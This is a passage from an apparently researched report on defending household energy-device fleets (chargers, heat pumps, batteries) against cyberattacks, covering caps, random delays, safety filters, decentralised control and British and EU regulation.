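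All these calculations assume that the segments share no flaw. Sungrow's four regional servers, described earlier, would not have met this condition. They all used the same faulty login software, so anyone who knew the flaw could have attacked all four in the same way.

Kuroptev and colleagues list virtual private networks, separate staff, unconnected systems, and independently developed hardware and software as ways to separate segments. A private network for each segment is fairly cheap, but it doesn't protect against a fault in software that every segment runs. Independent development addresses that fault but costs far more, and 86 independently written platforms for one country's chargers seem unrealistic. The researchers assume an attacker can break into ten segments at once, partly because many operators may buy their systems from the same few suppliers. This assumption allows for some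 shared flaws, but not for one that affects every segment.

Segmentation is mainly a defence against takeover. A false price still reaches the whole fleet if every segment uses the same price feed, as does a backdoor if every segment runs the same policy. An aggregator could reduce both risks by using different data suppliers for different segments and by giving a new policy to one segment at a time, making each segment a stage in the staged release described earlier.

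### Caps on power and rate of change

A cap limits how much power a device may draw or supply, and a ramp limit restricts how fast that power may change. If the device enforces them, both hold whether the bad command comes from a false price, a poisoned policy or an intruder. However, a ramp limit also slows the response to legitimate commands. The earlier fleet's chargers could change their power by only half a kilowatt every five minutes, which was too slow for services that need a response in seconds.

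*Cybersecurity Threats to Power Grid Operations from the Demand-Side Response Ecosystem* (Lakshminarayana, Chen and colleagues, 2023) recommends variable ramp limits rather than a single fixed value, because how much change a grid can tolerate depends on the place, the time and whether the change repeats. Variable limits suit the grid, but someone has to send each new limit to the devices, and an attacker might be able to use the same channel to loosen the limits. A fixed outer limit with a variable one inside it would be safer.

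A device's own limit can't cap the fleet's total demand. In a fleet of 200,000 chargers, every charger can obey its 7-kilowatt limit while the fleet adds 1,400 megawatts. Only a component with access to all the commands, such as the separate signing module described earlier, can limit the total.

An experiment in Belgium shows why it is worth backing up a software limit with a physical one. For *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning*, Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024) built four copies of a house's electrical installation, each with a real battery and solar panels and with equipment that imitated the household's demand and a car charger. They compared 48 days of results from a learned controller and three conventional or partly trained alternatives. A software layer corrected any command that would have taken more from the grid than the connection allowed.

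Partway through, the main circuit breaker of one house tripped. The software had counted only active power, which does useful work, and left out reactive power, which moves back and forth without doing any work but still adds to the current in the wires. The researchers corrected the formula. They also found that some batteries stopped discharging at low charge in ways the manufacturers' documents didn't mention, so the software sometimes relied on battery power that wasn't available.

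The houses exceeded the limit by 593.9 watt-hours under the learned controller, which was still exploring, and by 27.1 watt-hours under a set of simple rules produced by a training program. Both amounts are small, since one such connection can deliver about 9,000 watt-hours in an hour. Ruddick and colleagues call the software layer error-prone but found it useful for every controller, including the conventional ones.

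Nobody was attacking these houses, but the breaker worked when the software was wrong, and it would work the same way after a takeover. However, it protects the wiring and not the grid, and a main breaker cuts power to the refrigerator as well as the car.

### Random delays

If 200,000 chargers of 7 kilowatts start at the same moment, demand jumps by 1,400 megawatts. Suppose each charger instead waits for a random time between zero and ten minutes, with every delay equally likely. After t seconds the added demand is then about

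1,400 × t / 600 megawatts

Demand rises by about 2.3 megawatts per second. After ten seconds it is up by 23 megawatts, so the reserves have time to respond. After ten minutes it is up by the full 1,400 megawatts, the same increase as without the delay.

A random delay therefore helps protect grid frequency, where speed matters most, but does much less for an overloaded line or street transformer. The delay works against all three routes as long as the charger picks it. If the platform picks the delays and includes them in its commands, an intruder can set them all to zero.

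The idea is older than the concern about attacks. *Robust Broadcast-Communication Control of Electric Vehicle Charging* (2010) proposed random start times to keep cars from collectively overloading a local circuit. The utility would broadcast a single signal to all the cars to adjust how readily they connect. On a circuit with room for about 1,000 cars at once, the method used 95% of the capacity with very little risk of overload. Random start times can evidently leave little capacity unused, at least when drivers don't mind when their cars start charging.

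Random delays are less useful for grid services that pay for a fast response. Britain's *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require chargers to have a default random delay of up to ten minutes, but the delay doesn't apply while a charger is providing response services. The maximum delay must also be adjustable over the network, so the authorities or the company can lengthen it if ten minutes proves too short. An intruder on the platform may also be able to shorten it, depending on how the manufacturer protects the setting. A charger could accept longer delays from the platform but require a separately approved command for shorter ones.

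### Limits inside the device

Comfort limits keep a house above a minimum temperature, a battery above the owner's reserve, or a car's charge above what is needed for the morning. The French supermarket freezers lacked an effective limit of this kind. A controller that rejected a target of 50°C and stopped defrosting after an hour would have saved most of the food, even with the attackers in control.

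Such limits restrict how long an intruder can disrupt the grid, but not how suddenly. Suppose an intruder switches off heat pumps in houses at 20°C that cool by half a degree an hour. With a fixed minimum of 18°C, the pumps come back on after four hours, whatever the platform commands, but the grid still loses their demand in the first second. Many similar houses may also reach 18°C together and cause a rebound in demand, so the limit needs a random delay of its own.

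*Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (Stoll, Pottkamp et al., 2026) reports that Germany limits how far a network operator can throttle a home charger. When the operator must relieve a local line, the household keeps at least 4.2 kilowatts for the charger, so an 11-kilowatt charger can lose at most 6.8 kilowatts to such a command. The rule was meant to let people keep charging their cars, but it also reduces what a false command could do if the equipment in the house enforces it.

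Frequency limits work differently, because they make the device help the grid. A charger can measure the frequency at its own socket and reduce its power when the frequency falls, as Lakshminarayana and colleagues propose. In an invented rule, a 7-kilowatt charger may draw

7 × (f − 49.3) / 0.5 kilowatts

when the frequency f is between 49.3 and 49.8 hertz, its full power above that range and nothing below it. At 49.55 hertz the limit is 3.5 kilowatts. If a hostile command had started all 200,000 chargers, the same chargers would by then have taken back 700 of the 1,400 megawatts. The platform can't deceive them about the frequency, because they measure it themselves.

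Stoll and colleagues write that many German generators already have to ignore remote commands when the grid frequency strays more than about 0.2 to 0.5 hertz from its normal value, and change their output to correct it instead. They expect this to weaken some attacks when those attacks would be most dangerous.

Chargers that respond to grid frequency should reduce their power gradually and return to full power gradually, to avoid sudden changes in demand. In August 2019, small British generators switched off abruptly when the frequency changed too fast, which deepened the shortage. Responding to frequency does not protect an overloaded line, because the frequency can be normal while a line carries too much power.

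Local control also works for voltage. *Assessing the impact of cyber attacks manipulating distributed energy resources* (2022) simulated hostile commands to wind farms and other small generators. Transformers that adjusted the voltage automatically, using local measurements, could prevent more plants from disconnecting even when the attacker had compromised the central control and its communication links. The network company owned the transformers, so the aggregator's platform could not control them.

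### Safety filters

A safety filter checks each command from the policy against set limits. It passes on commands within the limits and either blocks the others or replaces them with the nearest permitted command. A penalty in the reward, by contrast, only discourages bad actions during training. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review, points out that such penalties can't guarantee safety at every step. It also notes that correction methods can leave small violations. In one case the voltage was still about 1% outside its limit, so a filter that corrects commands needs a fallback for those it can't repair.

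Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility*, simulated a learned heating controller for one room of a Swiss apartment. The grid operator could ask the room to use, say, 30% less energy than normal over several hours. The filter calculated

average = energy left in the budget / time left

highest permitted = average × (1 + tolerance)

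If 6 kilowatt-hours remain for three hours, the average is 2 kilowatts. With a tolerance of 20%, the filter would cut a command for 5 kilowatts to 2.4. The tolerance shrinks towards the end of the period, so the room can't exceed its energy budget at the last moment.

| One simulated month | Learned controller | Learned controller with filter | Simple thermostat rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost (Swiss francs) | 18.07 | 19.42 | 40.75 |
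| Discomfort (degrees outside the comfort range × hours) | 100.56 | 103.56 | 97.12 |
| Met every request from the grid operator | No | Yes | Did not take part |

The filter met every request while raising the cost by about 7% and discomfort by 3%, which seems a reasonable tradeoff. But Jüni and colleagues did not test it against an attacker, and false inputs could undermine it. The tolerance grows when electricity is cheap or the room is cold, so a falsely low price or temperature would loosen the filter. A false meter reading would be worse, because the filter would miscalculate how much energy is left. The filter would also enforce a false request.

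A filter can contain false inputs only if it has data that the attacker hasn't touched. It handles poisoning better, because its limits are written down and don't change when the policy does. It can contain a takeover only if it runs somewhere the intruder can't reach. Maleki and colleagues describe a proposal to put such checks on small servers near the devices. The servers would decide which commands each device may accept.

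### Does the command suit the conditions?

Simple limits can't stop a command that would be normal at another hour. Lakshminarayana and colleagues suggest comparing what the grid operator asked an aggregator to do with what the aggregator tells its devices to do. If the operator asked for 50 megawatts and the commands add up to 600, the check should block them. This would catch a crude takeover, but much of what a household fleet does, such as charging when electricity is cheap, doesn't start with a request from the grid operator, so the check would have nothing to compare it with.

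Blakely (2026), in *Checking DER Commands Against Grid Context Catches Credentialed Attacks Static Checks Miss*, tested a more general check at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. It covers an attacker who has a valid login and sends only values that operators often use. For each command, the check considers the nearby voltages, the hour, the electricity price, total demand and sunshine. It then finds the 25 past commands to similar devices that operators gave under the most similar conditions, and calculates

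score = | new command − median of those 25 past commands |

with each command expressed as a share of the device's largest past value. If the score is above a set threshold, the check refuses the command.

Blakely ran it on simulated local networks with 123 and 8,500 nodes and compared it with a check that verified only that the sender and value were familiar.

| Share of commands refused | Familiarity check | Check against conditions |
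|---|---|---|
| Misuse by an insider | 0% | 91.7% |
| Hostile commands to all the devices in a zone | 0% | 64.4% |
| Legitimate commands | 16.26% | 1.28% |

The familiarity check was much better at stopping other attacks, such as those on circuit breakers, which the new check didn't cover. Blakely recommends using both, but that would bring back the familiarity check's many false refusals. Even a false refusal rate of 1.28% may be too high for a busy fleet, and Blakely doubts a network could use the check without adjusting it first.

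The check also mostly allowed modest changes. In one scenario, the attacker reduced solar output, usually by small amounts, and the check blocked 3.9% of the commands. In a later test with a full range of reductions, it blocked about half. On the larger network, roughly a quarter of the hostile commands to generators, batteries and voltage equipment went to devices with no measurements nearby, and the check allowed all of them. This could be a serious gap for household fleets, because local networks often have few sensors.

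Blakely assumed that the attacker couldn't alter the measurements or the price feed. An attacker who took over the coordinator and also falsified these inputs could make a hostile command look appropriate, and so might get past a check that stops a takeover alone.

### When the guard has a weakness

Any filter or gateway between the platform and the devices is itself a computer and may have faults. The German smart-meter gateway is a good example because its security requirements are so strict. It is a box in the customer's home that connects network operators and energy companies to equipment such as heat pumps and solar inverters. The federal cybersecurity agency must certify each model, and all messages are encrypted.

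Stoll and colleagues found that encryption does not guarantee that a command arrives on time. It hides a message and reveals any alteration, but it doesn't prove that the message is recent. Someone who controls part of the network between the company and the home could delay a genuine command for hours without being able to read it. A command to reduce charging during the evening peak might then take effect in the middle of the night, when the grid has power to spare. The researchers confirmed the weakness in a laboratory on a gateway running certified software. They trace it to the official specifications rather than to one manufacturer's mistake.

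The device does the wrong thing even though the policy is sound, its inputs are true and nobody has taken over the platform, so this weakness doesn't fit neatly into any of the three routes.

How far an attacker could exploit this is uncertain. Stoll and colleagues estimate from device counts, without simulating the grid, that Germany has enough equipment for a large attack to affect the grid's frequency. The attacker would also have to recognise the right messages in encrypted traffic from a very large number of homes, and the researchers don't know whether a method that works for one home would work for many. Some of the other equipment in the laboratory was still in development, so the tests don't establish how products in people's homes would behave.

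The most direct remedy is a time stamp that lets the equipment reject old commands, like the expiry time in the signed commands described earlier. This adds very little data, but the equipment then needs a clock that an attacker can't change. The encrypted connection could also be renewed more often, but this adds traffic. The researchers did not test their remedies.

This suggests that a charger should keep its own power limit and random delay even when a certified gateway checks every command, but it is not a reason to do without gateways.

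### When contact is lost

An operator who discovers a takeover may have to disconnect the platform, so the devices need a safe way to operate without it. The British charger regulations require a charger to still be able to charge a car when it loses its connection. That protects the driver, but protecting the grid also requires that the chargers not all react to the disconnection at once.

Suppose 200,000 cars are set to start charging at eleven, when electricity is cheap, and the operator shuts down the platform at eight. If each charger's default is to start immediately, the shutdown adds 1,400 megawatts of demand. If the chargers keep following their last schedule, that schedule may have come from the attacker. A better default is for each charger to wait for a random delay, then switch to a stored timetable that the platform can't overwrite by itself.

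The stored timetable limits the harm from a faulty or hostile coordinator, but only after somebody notices the problem and disconnects it, or the attacker cuts the connection. Relying on the timetable costs little. Some cars will charge at a more expensive hour, and the fleet can't sell any services until the platform returns. It is encouraging that the wind turbines that lost their satellite link in 2022 and the Polish plants attacked in 2025 all kept generating without remote control. But no published test seems to have deliberately disconnected a large household fleet to see what its demand would do.

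The operator may also want a way to reach the devices when the internet is unavailable or unsafe. Maleki and colleagues describe a proposal to send instructions through the grid's frequency. A large consumer, such as an aluminium smelter, would vary its demand slightly in a pattern, and devices across the grid would detect the tiny changes in frequency and read them as an instruction to disconnect. Lakshminarayana and colleagues suggest that backup controls could be useful in an emergency but warn that they bring their own risks. A signal that can switch off every charger in a country would need at least as much protection as the platform it replaces.

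## Is a fleet safer without a central coordinator?

Removing the central coordinator limits what an intruder gains from a single break-in, and a charger can protect the grid without instructions by using its own frequency reading. But the devices may still share software with the same flaw, and it becomes harder to find hostile devices and shut them out.

### What a single breach reaches

*Holonic Graceful Transitions Across Centralized, Decentralized, Distributed, and Local Control* (Rafy, Patari and Srivastava, 2026) distinguishes four control designs by the information each controller uses. Under central control, a supervisor collects readings from every device and sends every command. Under regional control, a leader does this for one zone. Under distributed control, there is no leader, so each device exchanges short messages with its neighbours and works out its own command. Under local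 control, a device uses only its own readings and limits, though in practice many such devices also respond to a broadcast price.

| Design | What one breach can reach | What the grid operator can see and correct |
|---|---|---|
| Central coordinator | The whole fleet | Every device, unless the coordinator fails or sends false reports |
| Regional coordinators under a planner | One region, or the fleet if the breach is in the planner | Regional totals; can call on other regions |
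| Devices that negotiate with neighbours | One device, and others through its false messages | Little, unless devices also report to the operator |
| Devices that follow their own frequency or voltage reading | One device | Only the combined effect on the grid |
| Devices that follow a broadcast price | One device, or all of them through a false price | The combined effect; can change the price |

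*Peer-to-Peer Control of Microgrids* (2017) points out that regional coordinators don't remove the single point of failure, because a central controller still directs them, and that they can become new points of failure themselves. If a planner directs ten regional coordinators with 100 megawatts each, an intruder who compromises one coordinator controls 100 megawatts, while one who compromises the planner controls all 1,000. The regional coordinators protect against a hostile planner only if they refuse orders that exceed limits of their own.

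An attack on a central system can also leave the operator unable to see the devices, a risk that *Blockchain-Integrated Resilient Distributed Energy Resources Management System* describes. Nair, Srivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Resilience of the Electric Grid through Trustable IoT-Coordinated Assets*, simulated a regional design that can cope with part of this problem. Local operators schedule devices every minute, and an operator above them schedules the local areas every five minutes. Each participant gets a score:

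score = α × commitment + (1 − α) × trustability

Commitment measures how closely the participant has followed its past schedules. Trustability depends on whether the participant's readings and network traffic look abnormal. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two.

In one simulated attack on a 123-node network, demand rose by 36 kilowatts across ten locations, and the upper operator stopped receiving reports. It could still send instructions, and flexible devices elsewhere reduced demand enough to offset the whole increase. Nair and colleagues report similar success against attacks of 5 to 40% of peak load. However, the attacks they describe compromised devices, local sites and communication links, but never the upper operator. The results are therefore better evidence for handling compromised devices than for surviving a takeover of the upper operator.

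### Hostile households

Aldawsari and Pournaras (2025), in *Optimization under Attack*, simulated 1,000 households that coordinated their electricity use without a central controller. Each household had ten possible plans for the next 12 hours and chose the one with the lowest value of

α × cost to the group + β × its own discomfort, where α + β = 1

Hostile households gave more weight to their own comfort. Total demand stayed close to the desired level while β was below 0.8 and fewer than 30% of households were hostile. With β at 0.9 or more, performance got noticeably worse when 30% to 85% of households were hostile, and the researchers classed the system as collapsed above 85%.

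These thresholds come from tests in which the hostile households were selfish but did not try to cause a peak. "Collapse" is the researchers' name for the highest of three cost groups, which they separated using a statistical method, and it doesn't mean a blackout. In another of their tests, where 72 people decided how much data to share, costs stayed low only when fewer than 20% of participants were hostile and β was below 0.2. The results therefore don't justify treating 30% as a generally safe level for a fleet, and the study tested no defence.

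Deliberate falsification can do more damage with fewer participants. *Byzantine-Resilient Distributed P2P Energy Trading via Spatial-Temporal Anomaly Detection* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) simulated direct trading on a 15-node network. In this kind of trading, participants exchange figures over many rounds until they agree. A malicious participant falsified its network readings in every fifth round. The false readings still obeyed the physical laws of the network, which hid them from simpler checks.

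| | Energy traded | Rounds | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 300.9 kWh | 334 | 33 s |
| Attack | about 201 kWh, still fluctuating | no agreement after 500 | 49 s |
| Attack with detection | 300.9 kWh | 312 | 119 s |

With detection, each participant predicts the next figures from earlier rounds and from the physical relations between them. If a received figure is too far from the prediction, the participant uses the prediction instead. This restored trading fully but took about 3.6 times as much computing time as normal operation. On an 85-node network, each participant needed around 100 to 125 seconds, compared with about 5 without the detector. That is fast enough for a market that settles every 15 minutes, but not for a service that must respond within seconds.

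Once a hostile participant is found, the others need to ignore its messages. Frost and Nieße (2026), in *Architectures for Robust Self-Organizing Energy Systems under Information and Control Constraints*, compared two ways to do this in a simulated neighbourhood with one compromised participant. In the centralised version, a controller sent everyone a new communication plan that excluded the compromised participant. In the decentralised version, controllers warned their neighbours, who warned their own neighbours in turn. Both restored the quality of the group's plan to normal without slowing the planning, but the decentralised version sometimes raised the number of messages above the normal range.

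A central controller could also reassign the excluded participant's job, while a decentralised one often lacks the information to do so. Warnings passed between neighbours seem open to abuse, since a hostile participant could accuse an honest one. The experiment did not test this.

### Outvoting a few liars

Participants can limit the effect of false messages without knowing who sent them. In *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Online Resource Allocation*, Wang, Ling and colleagues (2025) consider a scheme in which each participant keeps its own estimate of a balancing price. The participant adjusts this estimate according to the gap between its planned power and the average demand, then averages it with its neighbours' estimates.

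One established defence is the trimmed mean, described earlier for federated learning. Without a coordinator, each participant discards the b highest and b lowest of its neighbours' values, then averages the rest with its own, where b is the largest number of neighbours assumed to be sending false values.

In an invented example, a household's own estimate is 20 pence. Four honest neighbours report 19, 20, 20 and 21, and a liar reports 0. A plain average gives 16.7. With b = 1, the household discards 0 and 21 and gets

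(19 + 20 + 20 + 20) / 4 = 19.75

Now suppose one of the neighbours at 20 is hostile too, and both liars report −1,000. The filter removes only one of them:

(−1,000 + 19 + 20 + 20) / 4 ≈ −235

If more than b neighbours send false values, they can shift the result by any amount. Setting b = 2 would remove two false values, but the household would then use only one neighbour's value. A household with only two neighbours would have to ignore both to use this filter.

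Some harm remains even when the bound holds. In the example, the filtered price is 19.75, but the honest average is 20. Wang and colleagues' own method combines other filters with clipping, which shrinks unusually large values. They prove limits on the extra cost and on the mismatch between supply and demand, but these limits grow in proportion to time. They consider this growth unavoidable under such attacks.

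Filtering messages also doesn't protect against a participant that agrees to a plan and then doesn't carry it out. *Resilient Distributed Energy Management for Systems of Interconnected Microgrids* (2018) proposes using stored energy to cover the gap and cutting connections to unreliable participants.

### The same flaw in every device

The choice of b depends on how many devices an attacker could compromise at once. *Impact of Cyber Failures on Operation and Adequacy of Multi-Microgrid Distribution Systems* (2022) treats the simultaneous failure of distributed controllers as extremely unlikely. That is reasonable if the controllers fail independently. If ten controllers are each down 1% of the time, the chance that all ten are down at once is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. But if all ten run the same faulty firmware (the software built into a device), an attacker may need only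 one flaw to disable them all.

Local control doesn't prevent an attacker from changing many devices at once, because manufacturers still update the devices from a central server. T&D World's *Cybersecurity Distributed Energy Resources and SCADA Systems* describes how a utility and a vendor reprogrammed many microinverters, the small inverters attached to solar panels, in one day. An intruder who could send approved updates might replace the devices' local rules just as quickly, and even a charger that ignores all outside commands would then follow the attacker's rules.

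*Cybersecurity in Centralised vs Decentralised Energy Systems* (Pourmirza, 2023) defines a decentralised energy system as one that multiple independent entities control. By that definition, a fleet of 100,000 chargers is only partly decentralised if each charger makes its own decisions but they all get their software from one manufacturer.

Learned controllers can share a policy in the same way. In *Safety Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control* (2024), separate agents act on their own local observations but all use the same trained parameters. Li, Mao and colleagues tested this practice in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), as part of 82,620 experiments on robot hands, drones, traffic lights and voltage control with 6 to 38 solar inverters. Sharing parameters often made the agents perform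 worse, both normally and under disturbance. They suggest that a shared policy relies on the other agents behaving as it does, so it copes badly when some don't. But they found that sharing helped when the agents were alike, as many home chargers are. This is another reason to doubt that giving homes different policies would make a fleet safer.

Their experiments also show why testing with one hostile home is not enough. They compared small disturbances to every agent with larger disturbances to a single agent, and found that a group's resistance to one kind was a poor predictor of its resistance to the other. A group that tolerates false reports from one battery might still respond badly to a slightly false price sent to every home.

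### What a central team does better

Household customers aren't skilled at securing their devices, according to a presentation by NREL, a US national energy laboratory. Many attacks use known flaws, and Utility Dive reports that exploitation of known flaws in vendors' systems was the most common issue NERC saw in 2022. A central team can install a fix on every device without waiting for the owners. T&D World adds that a central service can change user accounts on all devices with a few commands, restrict what each user may do and keep a record of activity. The update channel could spread an attack, but it is also the quickest way to stop one. None of these sources includes a measurement of how much faster a central team would be.

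A central team can also compare homes. It might spot a problem when 10,000 cars charge at the same odd hour, even though one car doing so means nothing. But in Frost and Nieße's earlier tests, a separate detector for each participant found false data better than one that watched the whole network, probably because it could concentrate on one participant's behaviour. Grouping similar equipment didn't help either.

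All the detectors needed to read the contents of messages, because timing and traffic alone were not enough. This favours detection inside the home, so that private data can stay there. Frost and Nieße suggest adding a central detector that watches only the general pattern of communication. Their tests had just one compromised participant, so they couldn't show whether a central view would be better at spotting a small change in thousands of homes.

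Rafy and colleagues tested an intermediate design in which each controller also uses evidence from its neighbours. They connected small physical computers to a simulated network and falsified the voltage readings of one device. That device's detector raised an alarm, but there was little effect at its neighbour. The device switched to local control while the neighbour continued to cooperate. The local control rule still relied on the device's own voltage reading, so it would presumably work best with a sensor the attacker can't reach. Neighbours running the same compromised software would not provide independent evidence.

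### Which design suits which threat

The case for local control is strongest when an attacker takes over the coordinator. *Empowering the Grid* (2024) simulated 14 seconds of malicious central commands to inverters. Local controllers, using their own measurements, kept the commands from pushing the frequency beyond safe limits. The devices can do this while still accepting ordinary central commands, so the result supports letting them reject unsafe commands more than it supports removing the coordinator.

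A learned coordinator can help defend a fleet when some of its devices are compromised. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for DER Cyber-Attack Mitigation* (2020) trained a controller to change the settings of healthy inverters to calm the oscillations that compromised ones caused. In the morning it could do so without reducing solar output, but at midday it had to give up some. Healthy inverters with fixed local rules could not have adjusted their settings this way.

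A false price in a shared feed reaches the devices with or without a coordinator, but an attacker would have to falsify local frequency readings one device at a time. None of the designs protects against a flaw in shared firmware or a backdoor in a shared policy. Defending against these requires different software in different parts of the fleet, or a team that can replace the software quickly.

Giving up coordination would also have drawbacks on ordinary nights. No published study seems to have tested central, regional and local control on the same household fleet. In the Alberta car-charging experiment, however, central scheduling lowered peak demand, while separate responses to cheap hours raised it. Central control can also need less communication. When Rafy and colleagues disturbed several zones at once, their system switched from distributed to central control, and coordination traffic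 dropped sharply.

The evidence on the whole favours a central coordinator for normal operation and devices that can manage without it. *A Resilience-Oriented Centralised-to-Decentralised Framework for Networked Microgrids Management* (2021) proposes a switch of this kind for extreme events that cut local networks off from the main grid. The decision to switch should not depend on the platform, because an intruder there could block it. Rafy and colleagues leave it to the devices, which must stay in each mode for a minimum time and change their commands gradually:

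command = (1 − w) × old command + w × new command

where w rises from 0 to 1 during the change. A household fleet would need something similar, probably with random delays as well, so that the devices don't all abandon their coordinator at the same moment.

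## What do the rules require of companies that control household devices?

As of December 2026, few binding rules deal specifically with companies that control household devices. The rules in force mostly cover the devices themselves or a company's general computer security. Britain has planned the most specific rules, but companies there won't need a licence until March 2028. No rule in Britain, the EU or the United States appears to limit the total power one company may control. The EU's AI Act mentions attacks on learned models, but it may not apply to most coordinators.

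### British rules for devices

The smart charger regulations of 2021 already require the random delay in private car chargers sold in Great Britain. The Office for Product Safety and Standards enforces the regulations. Since the end of 2022, the rules have also set security requirements, including encrypted communications. These duties fall on the seller, so chargers must have the delay even if the aggregator that later controls them has no security duties of its own. The regulations don't cover heat pumps or home batteries.

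The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026), a consultation response, gives 31 December 2027 as the start date for rules on household appliances. From then on, new electric heating appliances must have smart functions, and home batteries and chargers must meet minimum technical requirements. The government planned to publish the final regulations before the end of 2026.

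These rules will also increase the number of devices that companies can control, which is part of their purpose. The government wants flexible demand to grow from around 2.5 gigawatts in 2023 to between 10 and 12 gigawatts by 2030. One respondent to the consultation worried that customers would complain about unfamiliar features such as the random delay, and that companies would face unfair penalties as a result.

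### Who will need a British licence?

Companies will need a licence or an exemption to control household devices if both Houses of Parliament approve the draft regulations, *The Electricity Act 1989 (Load Control Licence) Regulations 2026* (2026). The government planned to submit them in autumn 2026. The energy regulator, Ofgem, expects to open licence applications in March 2027, and a year later it will become an offence to control household devices without a licence or an exemption.

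At first the licence will cover private electric cars and their chargers, electric heating and home batteries. It distinguishes two roles. A load controller creates a command for one of these devices, or alters a command to change what the device does. A flexibility service provider has the contract with the household. An aggregator may be both.

The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero distinguishes commands from information. Commands include an instruction to start charging at 1 a.m. or a limit of 5 kilowatts between 5 and 7 p.m. A tariff or weather forecast is information if the device's own software determines the response. A company that only supplies information doesn't need a licence, provided it hasn't configured the devices to respond in a particular way and doesn't know how they are likely to respond. Some suppliers of shared feeds therefore don't need a licence, even though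 a false price can make many devices act together.

The licence also doesn't cover software updates that don't change how a device responds to commands. One respondent asked the government to include them. Otherwise, the licence would not require a manufacturer that only sends updates to protect its update channel.

Eleven of the 31 organisations that answered the question about load controllers disagreed with the proposed definition. Several objected that it would cover routine optimisation, such as a cloud service that runs an appliance cheaply for its owner. Some warned that manufacturers might remove smart features to avoid being regulated. Energy Systems Catapult, a British research organisation, asked the government in its *Response to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero’s consultation* to target only those who control load.

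The government narrowed the definition and proposed a new exemption. A notice from the same day in August, also titled *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026), explains that a company would be exempt if it controls devices only for the consumer's benefit. A company would not qualify if it trades in the wholesale market or sells services to grid operators, even if nobody can show that this business involves the devices. Nor would it qualify if it controls devices under contract for a company that does either.

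The exemption keeps costs down for manufacturers, but it is hard to justify on security grounds. The harm from a takeover depends on how many devices the platform can command, whatever the company normally uses it for. A heat pump manufacturer could be exempt even though an intruder in its cloud service could switch off as many heat pumps as an intruder at a licensed aggregator. The department argues that the licence exists to support a more flexible grid, and that these companies provide it no direct benefit.

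### What a licence will require

The licence's security conditions are based on Britain's rules for essential services, the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations. Companies will have to show that they meet a version of the Cyber Assessment Framework, the government's standard for judging how well an organisation manages security risks. Eighteen of the 22 organisations that commented on these conditions supported them.

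Newly licensed companies will have 18 months from March 2028 to show that they comply, so some may not have to do so until September 2029. Some respondents wanted 24 months because large companies depend on outside suppliers and old systems. Others said they couldn't judge the deadline before seeing the final requirements. The government kept the 18-month deadline, promised to publish the requirements well in advance, and will let Ofgem grant extensions.

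Companies also feared having to stop operating if Ofgem didn't process their applications in time. In *Smart Secure Electricity Systems* (2026), which sets out its plans for the licence, Ofgem decided to automatically grant any application still pending after nine months. This protects companies from delays at the regulator, but a company could receive a licence before anyone has finished assessing its application.

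The load control check is the condition most relevant to false inputs. It requires companies to consider what their commands could do to the devices and the grid, use trusted and validated data, and look for irregularities. Comparing a price feed with published market prices would probably count.

Six of the 25 organisations that answered the question on this check disagreed with its wording. They considered "unintended or adverse consequences" too broad and pointed out that a company may not be able to see how devices are performing or what is happening on the local network. The government replied that companies need only take reasonable steps against foreseeable risks. It kept the condition and promised guidance, but asked companies which checks they already use, so the details are evidently still undecided.

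### Large and small fleets

Britain also plans stricter duties for companies that control the largest fleets of devices. According to the government factsheet *Large load controllers*, updated in March 2026, no law then imposed cyber security duties on these companies. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would treat a company as an operator of an essential service if the devices it controls have a combined capacity of at least 300 megawatts, which is about 43,000 home chargers of 7 kilowatts each. The company would have to manage its security risks and report serious incidents, and the department and Ofgem would regulate it jointly.

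The threshold is based on the capacity stated by device manufacturers. This overstates what a fleet can do on most evenings, but it is easy to check and hard for a company to dispute. Kraken's household fleet, at 2.5 gigawatts, is more than eight times the threshold. The rules also cover intermediaries that a load controller has authorised to change its commands.

According to UK Parliament, the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* passed the House of Commons in June 2026 and was in committee in the House of Lords in September. It was still before Parliament on 19 October, when the government proposed another amendment. After the bill passes, secondary legislation will still be needed to bring the duties for load controllers into force.

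The government is considering a licence exemption for small companies. Its August notice lists possible limits of 1, 5, 10 and 35 megawatts. The highest would exempt a company with roughly 5,000 chargers. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero says the licence could cost some small companies more than 10% of their revenue, but admits that its evidence on costs is limited.

The department expects an attack on a single small company to have local and short-lived effects, and considers a national impact unlikely. It recognises that the risk would be higher if the company's devices were concentrated in one area. The department did not ask for views on denying the exemption to companies with concentrated devices, because such a rule would be too complex for the first phase. It might instead require exempt companies to hold a basic security certificate, but Ofgem might have little ability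 to check that they keep it.

This reasoning applies to one company at a time, but several exempt companies could run the same software and share its flaws. If the software supplier created the commands itself, it would probably count as a load controller, with all those devices included in its total. If it only sold software that each company ran separately, nobody would add up the devices across companies.

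### European rules

The EU has no licence for aggregators, but three of its laws apply to different parts of the chain from coordinator to device.

The EU's NIS2 directive on the security of important services explicitly covers companies that provide aggregation and demand response, generally if they have at least 50 employees, or both turnover and total assets above €10 million. These companies must manage their security risks and give a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours. EU countries had to put the directive into national law by October 2024, but many were late. Because the threshold is based on the size of the business, a company with 30 employees could control a very large fleet of devices and still fall below it.

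The EU's electricity cybersecurity code, in force since June 2024, covers aggregation and comes closer to measuring the danger to the grid. National authorities use an index of how much a cyberattack on a company could disturb electricity flows between countries, and companies above certain thresholds must adopt minimum or advanced security controls. The thresholds come from EU-wide risk assessments, and the duties take effect in stages over several years. Applying thresholds to each company separately misses the combined risk from smaller companies, but an authority may also include them if one attack could plausibly affect them all and their combined score is high enough.

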